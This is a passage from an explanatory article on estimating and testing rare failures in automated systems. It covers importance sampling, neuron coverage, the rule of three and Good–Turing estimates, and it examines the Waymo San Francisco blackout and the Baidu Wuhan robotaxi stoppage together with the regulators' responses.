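*Q* is the expected total reward after that disturbance, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, and *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the solver has tried the disturbance there. Suppose that in 100 visits it has delayed a schedule 90 times, with an average reward of −4, and dropped a reading 10 times, with an average of −5. With *c* = 1, the values are −3.8 and −4.3, so it delays the schedule again. With *c* = 3, they are −3.3 and −3.0, so it drops a reading, which it has tried less often.

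Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the scenario, and that the solver may settle on a failure that is not the most likely one. They also argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit for every other failure sequence. However, the total probability of failure can exceed that limit. A million sequences with a probability of one in a billion each would together cause a failure in one run out of a thousand.

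### Importance sampling

To estimate the total probability of failure, a team can use importance sampling. It makes rare faults common in the tests, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

*N* is the number of tests, and *F* is 1 if a test fails and 0 if it passes. *p*(*x*) is the probability of the test's conditions in real use, and *q*(*x*) is their probability in the tests.

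Suppose the living-room sensor sticks on 1 winter night in 1,000 and the broadband fails on 1 in 100, independently of each other. Both then happen on 1 night in 100,000. In 1,000 simulated nights, the team introduces each fault with a probability of one half, so about 250 nights have both. The house gets too cold on 200 of those and on none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.25 = 0.00004, so the estimate is

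$$\hat{p}=\frac{200\times 0.00004}{1000}=0.000008$$

That is 8 failures per million nights, with a margin of error of about 12%. The team would have to simulate about 25 million nights to see 200 failures if the faults occurred at their real frequencies.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in the tests, not mistakes in the assumed probabilities. If sensors stick on 1 night in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Wrongly assuming that the faults are independent can make the estimate even less accurate. Suppose a shared power problem takes down the broadband on half the nights when the sensor sticks. Both faults then occur on 1 night in 2,000, and the true rate is 50 times the estimate. In 100,000 homes, that means 40 cold houses a night instead of roughly one. The team can recalculate the result for different probabilities without repeating the tests, because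 only the weights change.

Importance sampling also works badly if the team makes the wrong conditions common. Suppose a combination occurs on 1 night in 100, but the team includes it in only 1 test in 10,000. Most sets of 1,000 tests would not contain it. If one did and the device failed, that result would have a weight of 100 and add 10 percentage points to the estimate.

### Comparisons with random testing

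Random tests cover most combinations quickly, but covering the last few takes many more tests. On average, 20 random tests of the heating controller would cover about 155 of the 200 pairs, and 60 would cover all but about three. In a NIST example with ten factors of four values each, a covering array needs 151 tests to include every three-way combination, while random choice needs more than 900.

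Recent comparisons with random testing have given mixed results. Naziri and Stocco's search around near misses exposed more than twice as many failures as random testing, but in robot-arm tests by Tian and colleagues, random selection revealed more distinct kinds of failure than planned selection. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a method can find many failures of only a few kinds.

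Choosing faults adaptively can also cover more of a system than following a fixed plan. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, studied data centres that detect and repair their own faults. They used repair records to map 34 paths along which a fault can spread between parts of one system. The existing plan of 233 tests exercised only 7 of these paths. Their program prioritised common faults, faults with wide effects and untested paths, and it covered all 34 paths in 10 scenarios.

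Each scenario takes more work than an ordinary test, so the researchers also compared estimated effort, which was about 60 units instead of 233. But this part of the study was a simulation based on past records, and the team physically confirmed only four paths, on a newer system. The researchers counted paths, not failures, so their comparison does not show that adaptive choice finds more failures per test.

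The evidence is even weaker for tests written by language models. Neither FaultGene nor Pasandideh and Rettberg's study of image faults shows whether these tests find more failures than the same number of randomly chosen tests.

### Neuron coverage

Developers of conventional software often measure the share of code their tests run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of the network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold chosen by the tester in at least one test. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes finer versions, including one that divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

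The argument for neuron coverage is that neurons no test activates may hide a problem, as untested lines of code can. *DeepXplore* also showed that full coverage can be hard to reach. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

Other results are less favourable. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all neurons, and reports that unusual behaviour still appeared after coverage reached 100%. The contrast with the digit images suggests that coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that higher coverage is a poor guide to how well a network withstands disturbed inputs.

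In slides for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak reject structural coverage for neural networks and recommend measuring combinations and sequences of inputs. Arif and colleagues object that neuron coverage does not correspond to conditions that matter in use, such as blur or poor light. In the heating controller, a week of ordinary readings with no sensor faults might activate every neuron in a small model. Adding a test with a stuck sensor would then leave neuron coverage at 100%, even if the test showed that the fault left the house cold.

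## Why edge-case coverage stays incomplete

A heating controller could pass every test in a covering array and still leave someone cold on a night unlike any of the tests. There are too many combinations of conditions to test them all, and a fault that occurs once in several years will usually not appear during a few months of testing.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the controller runs for *n* nights without a failure, and *p* is its unknown probability of failing on any one night. If the nights are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

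$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a heating controller runs for 300 nights without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its nightly failure rate is about 1%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of nights). A controller that fails on 1% of nights would leave the house cold about twice in a six-month winter, but would still have about a 5% chance of passing the 300-night test.

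If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours of testing is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when *T* is about 3/*λ*. To claim with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once per 10,000 hours, a team needs about 30,000 failure-free hours, or nearly three and a half years with one device. If one failure occurs during testing, the total rises to about 47,000 hours.

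A hundred devices can collect 30,000 hours in 12.5 days, but the calculation assumes that the test conditions are representative of normal use. A 12.5-day test in January doesn't cover summer conditions or ageing, and it is too short to reveal a fault in the millisecond counter that overflows after 49.7 days. Simulating one January night 1,000 times with the same random numbers gives the same result each time, so it counts as one run. Varied simulations count only to the extent that the simulator matches reality. Tests from a covering array or a search don't count towards the 30,000 hours, because the team didn't choose them according to how often their conditions occur in normal use.

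Updating the model also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because retraining can change any of its outputs. A team with 40 test devices collects about 29,000 hours a month, so if it updates the model monthly, each version is replaced just before it reaches 30,000 hours. The team can replay its old recordings through the new model. If both versions give the same commands throughout, the old hours still provide some evidence about the new version. But this comparison can't cover rare situations that the recordings don't contain.

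Testing cannot feasibly verify much stricter targets, as NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a target of one failure in a billion hours, as for critical aircraft controls, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of testing on 1,000 computers. Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs would still take too much testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on the output, helps only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and proving independence at such low failure rates would be as hard as proving the original claim.

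Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar statistics to driverless cars. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than with human drivers, if no deaths occur in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
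| The cars' death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is 20% lower than with human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

By August 2026, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). That is still less than Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million for deaths, and it took years of public service, not testing before release. Injuries are more frequent, so their figure for those is only 3.9 million miles, and Waymo has driven enough to measure them. The company estimates that its cars have 94% fewer collisions with serious injuries than human drivers, though that figure also depends on how it chose the drivers for comparison.

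### Kinds of event nobody has seen

A failure rate doesn't show whether the next failure will be a familiar one. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a way to estimate this and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the maker of the heating controller has 50 incident reports from customers:

| Kind of incident | Reports |
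|---|---|
| Motion sensor missed someone sitting still | 20 |
| Broadband failed | 14 |
| Sensor battery ran flat | 8 |
| Temperature reading stuck | 3 |
| Reptile tank under the sensor | 1 |
| Decorator painted over the sensor | 1 |
| Resident moved the sensor to the bathroom | 1 |
| Power cut reset the clock | 1 |
| Two schedules arrived in reverse order | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next report is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of reports. Here that is 5/50, or 10%. The reasoning is that if one report is removed, its kind is missing from the other 49 only if it was the only report of that kind, which is true for 5 of the 50.

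With so few reports, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The estimate also depends on how the maker sorts the reports. If it files the reptile tank, the paint and the bathroom under "sensor in a bad place", only two kinds of incident are left that occurred once, and the estimate drops to 4%. The method doesn't measure how many unseen kinds exist or how dangerous they are, and a new one could be as minor as a cool bedroom or as serious as a burst pipe.

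The coupon-collector problem asks how long it takes to see every kind. Suppose there are *m* kinds of unusual driving scenario, all equally likely. When *k* of them are still unseen, each new scenario has a *k*/*m* chance of being one of those, so the average wait is *m*/*k* scenarios. Adding up the waits gives

$$m\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of unusual scenario, a car has to meet about 7,500 scenarios on average to see every kind. After the first 1,000 scenarios, about 370 kinds are still unseen, and finding the last kind alone takes 1,000 scenarios on average. If the car meets one unusual scenario every 1,000 miles, seeing every kind takes about 7.5 million miles.

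Real scenarios are not equally likely, so it takes longer to encounter every kind. Encountering just ten kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles would take about 290 million miles of driving.

How much it helps to fix observed failures also depends on how many kinds of event cause them. Imagine two companies whose cars each fail once in a million miles. At one, all the failures come from 10 kinds of event, each occurring once in 10 million miles. At the other, they come from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 29 million miles, each company has seen about 29 failures. The first has probably met all or nearly all of its 10 kinds and can fix them. The second has almost certainly seen 29 different kinds, and fixing every one lowers its failure rate by only 0.03%. Koopman calls such a large collection of rare events the "long tail". The Good–Turing estimate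 distinguishes the two companies, because it would be around 5% at the first and close to 100% at the second.

Both calculations assume that the events are independent, that their mix stays the same and that somebody notices each event and classifies it correctly. Any of these assumptions can fail on a real road. Cities change junctions and new kinds of scooter appear, so the list of scenarios keeps growing. A single power cut can also stop hundreds of cars, and counting each one as a separate observation would make a rare event look common.

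### Large fleets and shared causes

Suppose an event occurs once per million device-hours. A household with one heating controller would encounter it once every 114 years on average, and a 30,000-hour test would have a 3% chance of including it. In a fleet of 100,000 running controllers, it would occur about every ten hours, or nearly 900 times a year.

Those events are at least spread out, so a support team can deal with them one at a time. A shared cause can affect every device at once. If each of the 100,000 controllers is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, the number offline at any moment is almost always between 900 and 1,100. If cloud service outages cause that 1% instead, normally no controllers are offline, but all 100,000 are offline together for about 88 hours a year. A test of one controller would measure 1% downtime in both cases.

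A larger fleet doesn't provide evidence about shared causes of failure any faster. In one week, 100,000 controllers run for 16.8 million device-hours, but their shared cloud service runs for only one week. By the rule of three, a week without an outage shows only that outages occur fewer than three times a week. To show that they occur less than once a year, the maker needs three years without an outage.

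### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

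In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) states that some traffic lights were out by noon, but its cars had no notable problems with them at first. At about 17:00, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. At 17:46, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

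Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, so there was about one assistant for every 36 cars.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose it has 70 assistants, and each takes one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 80, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. A test with ten cars would not reveal this, because an assistant would always be free.

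Later counts show how large the disruption was:

| Quantity | Number | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the blackout area between 12:00 and 23:00 | 829 | Some spent only part of that time there |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers |
| Manual removals | At least 63 | Includes cars parked out of the way of traffic |
| Removals by emergency workers | At least 2 | The city's emergency director described many more |

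SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area. The higher figure must count stops rather than cars, and a Waymo spokesperson's comments to The Voice of San Francisco indicate that some cars stopped more than once. The number of removals is more certain. According to Waymo's filing, the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the 1,593 stops. That leaves at most 63 removals, and SFCTA gives 63 as the minimum.

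CBS News also reports that the cars lost their mobile connection. In its filing, Waymo instead blames slow answers from its assistants. They could hardly have received so many requests if most cars had been offline, though some cars may also have lost their connection.

According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the assistance system treats each car separately.

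Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. It has since added an alert that detects a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the city's supervisors that cars in a marked region don't need to contact an assistant at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told the supervisors that it had increased training for its hotline staff, but it declined to say when it would be able to respond faster.

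Researchers disagree about what Waymo should have changed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that operators need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued to CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. Waymo's update reduces requests for human help, which prevents the queue but also removes a human check at junctions where the software's confidence may be low. Extra remote staff would keep that check, but most would have little to do on an ordinary day.

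### How the regulators responded

The Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped and why. Waymo claimed at a hearing on 9 January 2026 that the number of stops was confidential, then published it three weeks later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was already drafting new rules for driverless vehicles, and it adopted them in April. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several directly relevant to the blackout. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an emergency zone, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also report system failures and vehicles that can't move. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but they don't guarantee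 that a car can get out of a traffic jam in time.

California's governor later signed SB 1246, which adds penalties when robotaxis block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. During a system-wide failure, companies will also have to give local authorities the location and status of their vehicles. The law doesn't take effect until July 2028, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

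### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu robotaxis stopped on busy roads in Wuhan. Police said more than 100 had stopped and gave the preliminary cause as a "system malfunction", without further detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road.

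A lost connection to the cloud is a plausible cause of the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, but nobody has confirmed it publicly. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports this cause in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), without naming a source, and says that the lost connection triggered a safety strategy that stopped the cars where they were. One passenger said that customer service had blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). As of that article, published in September, Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

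Knowing how many cars kept running would help narrow down the cause. The Los Angeles Times puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet in the hundreds, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000. If the larger figure is right and most of those cars were on the road, the fault affected only about a tenth of them. That would fit a problem in one part of the network or one group of cars better than a complete cloud failure.

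China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles after the incident, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. A draft national standard described by Phoenix would require a car's onboard systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. Robotaxis were back in three Wuhan districts by early August, as 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported.

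### Safety arguments from design

A manufacturer can limit the harm from events it has not foreseen. For example, it could add a simple thermostat, with its own sensor, that starts the boiler whenever the indoor temperature falls to 16 °C.

The thermostat also makes rare failures easier to rule out, but only if it and the controller fail independently. Suppose each fails on 1 night in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on 1 night in a million. Testing the pair directly for that rate would take 3 million nights without a joint failure, while testing each part for its own rate takes 3,000 nights without a failure. But if damp beside the boiler disables both on 1 night in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often as expected, and a 3,000-night test of each part would probably miss this.

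A design argument holds only if its assumptions are true. A car that requests help in uncertain situations and waits for a response seems safe, provided that the response comes promptly. In San Francisco, many cars at once did not get prompt responses. Once the team has written down such assumptions, it can test them directly, for instance by sending as many simulated requests as a whole fleet could make to the real assistance centre.

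### Staged release

In a staged release, the manufacturer starts with a few devices and adds more as results come in. If an event occurs once per million hours of operation, there is about a 7% chance that it will occur while the heating controller runs for a month in 100 homes. Running it for a month in 1,000 homes raises the chance to about 52%, with 99,000 future customers still unaffected.

The early stages of testing can't establish very low failure rates. California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to offer a commercial service with ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that failures occur less than once in about 17,000 miles. The rules also require a safety case, so mileage isn't the only evidence a company must provide.

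Some problems, such as the queue for Waymo's assistants, appear only in large fleets. Koopman and Cummings told Reuters that companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep encountering situations they have no script for.

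In August 2026, Waymo received permission to expand across 18 California counties and promised to do so gradually. In November, the DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Staged expansion lets a regulator bar the cars from one type of road without shutting down the whole service, but by then the public has already shared that road with them.

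### Monitoring in use and new tests

Monitoring can reveal failures too rare to appear before release. California requires robotaxi companies to report long stops as well as collisions, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. But Waymo points out that without an expert reviewing each stop, it isn't always clear whether the car really needed help.

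A monitor also misses failures that don't show up in the device's data. On the January night with the stuck sensor, the device would look healthy to the manufacturer. If the connection fails, the monitoring data stop too, so the manufacturer can't tell how cold the house has become. The manufacturer could give a few hundred volunteers a separate thermometer with its own mobile connection, but that sample would miss most rare events.

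Even a clear warning helps only if someone can act on it. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo's new alert should shorten that delay, but cars already stuck in traffic will still need somewhere to go.

A team can turn an incident into new tests. For the blackout, it could vary the number of dark signals, the size of the fleet and the number of assistants on duty. These tests protect against similar blackouts, but not against other causes that can affect many cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of battery in heavy traffic and blocked the road during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. A blackout test would have found this only if it lasted long enough to drain the batteries. Koopman told Reuters that after the blackout,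 regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could damage roads, power lines and the mobile network together.

Each fix also changes the software. If cars no longer request confirmation during a blackout, their earlier crossings with an assistant's help provide little evidence of how safely they cross without that help.
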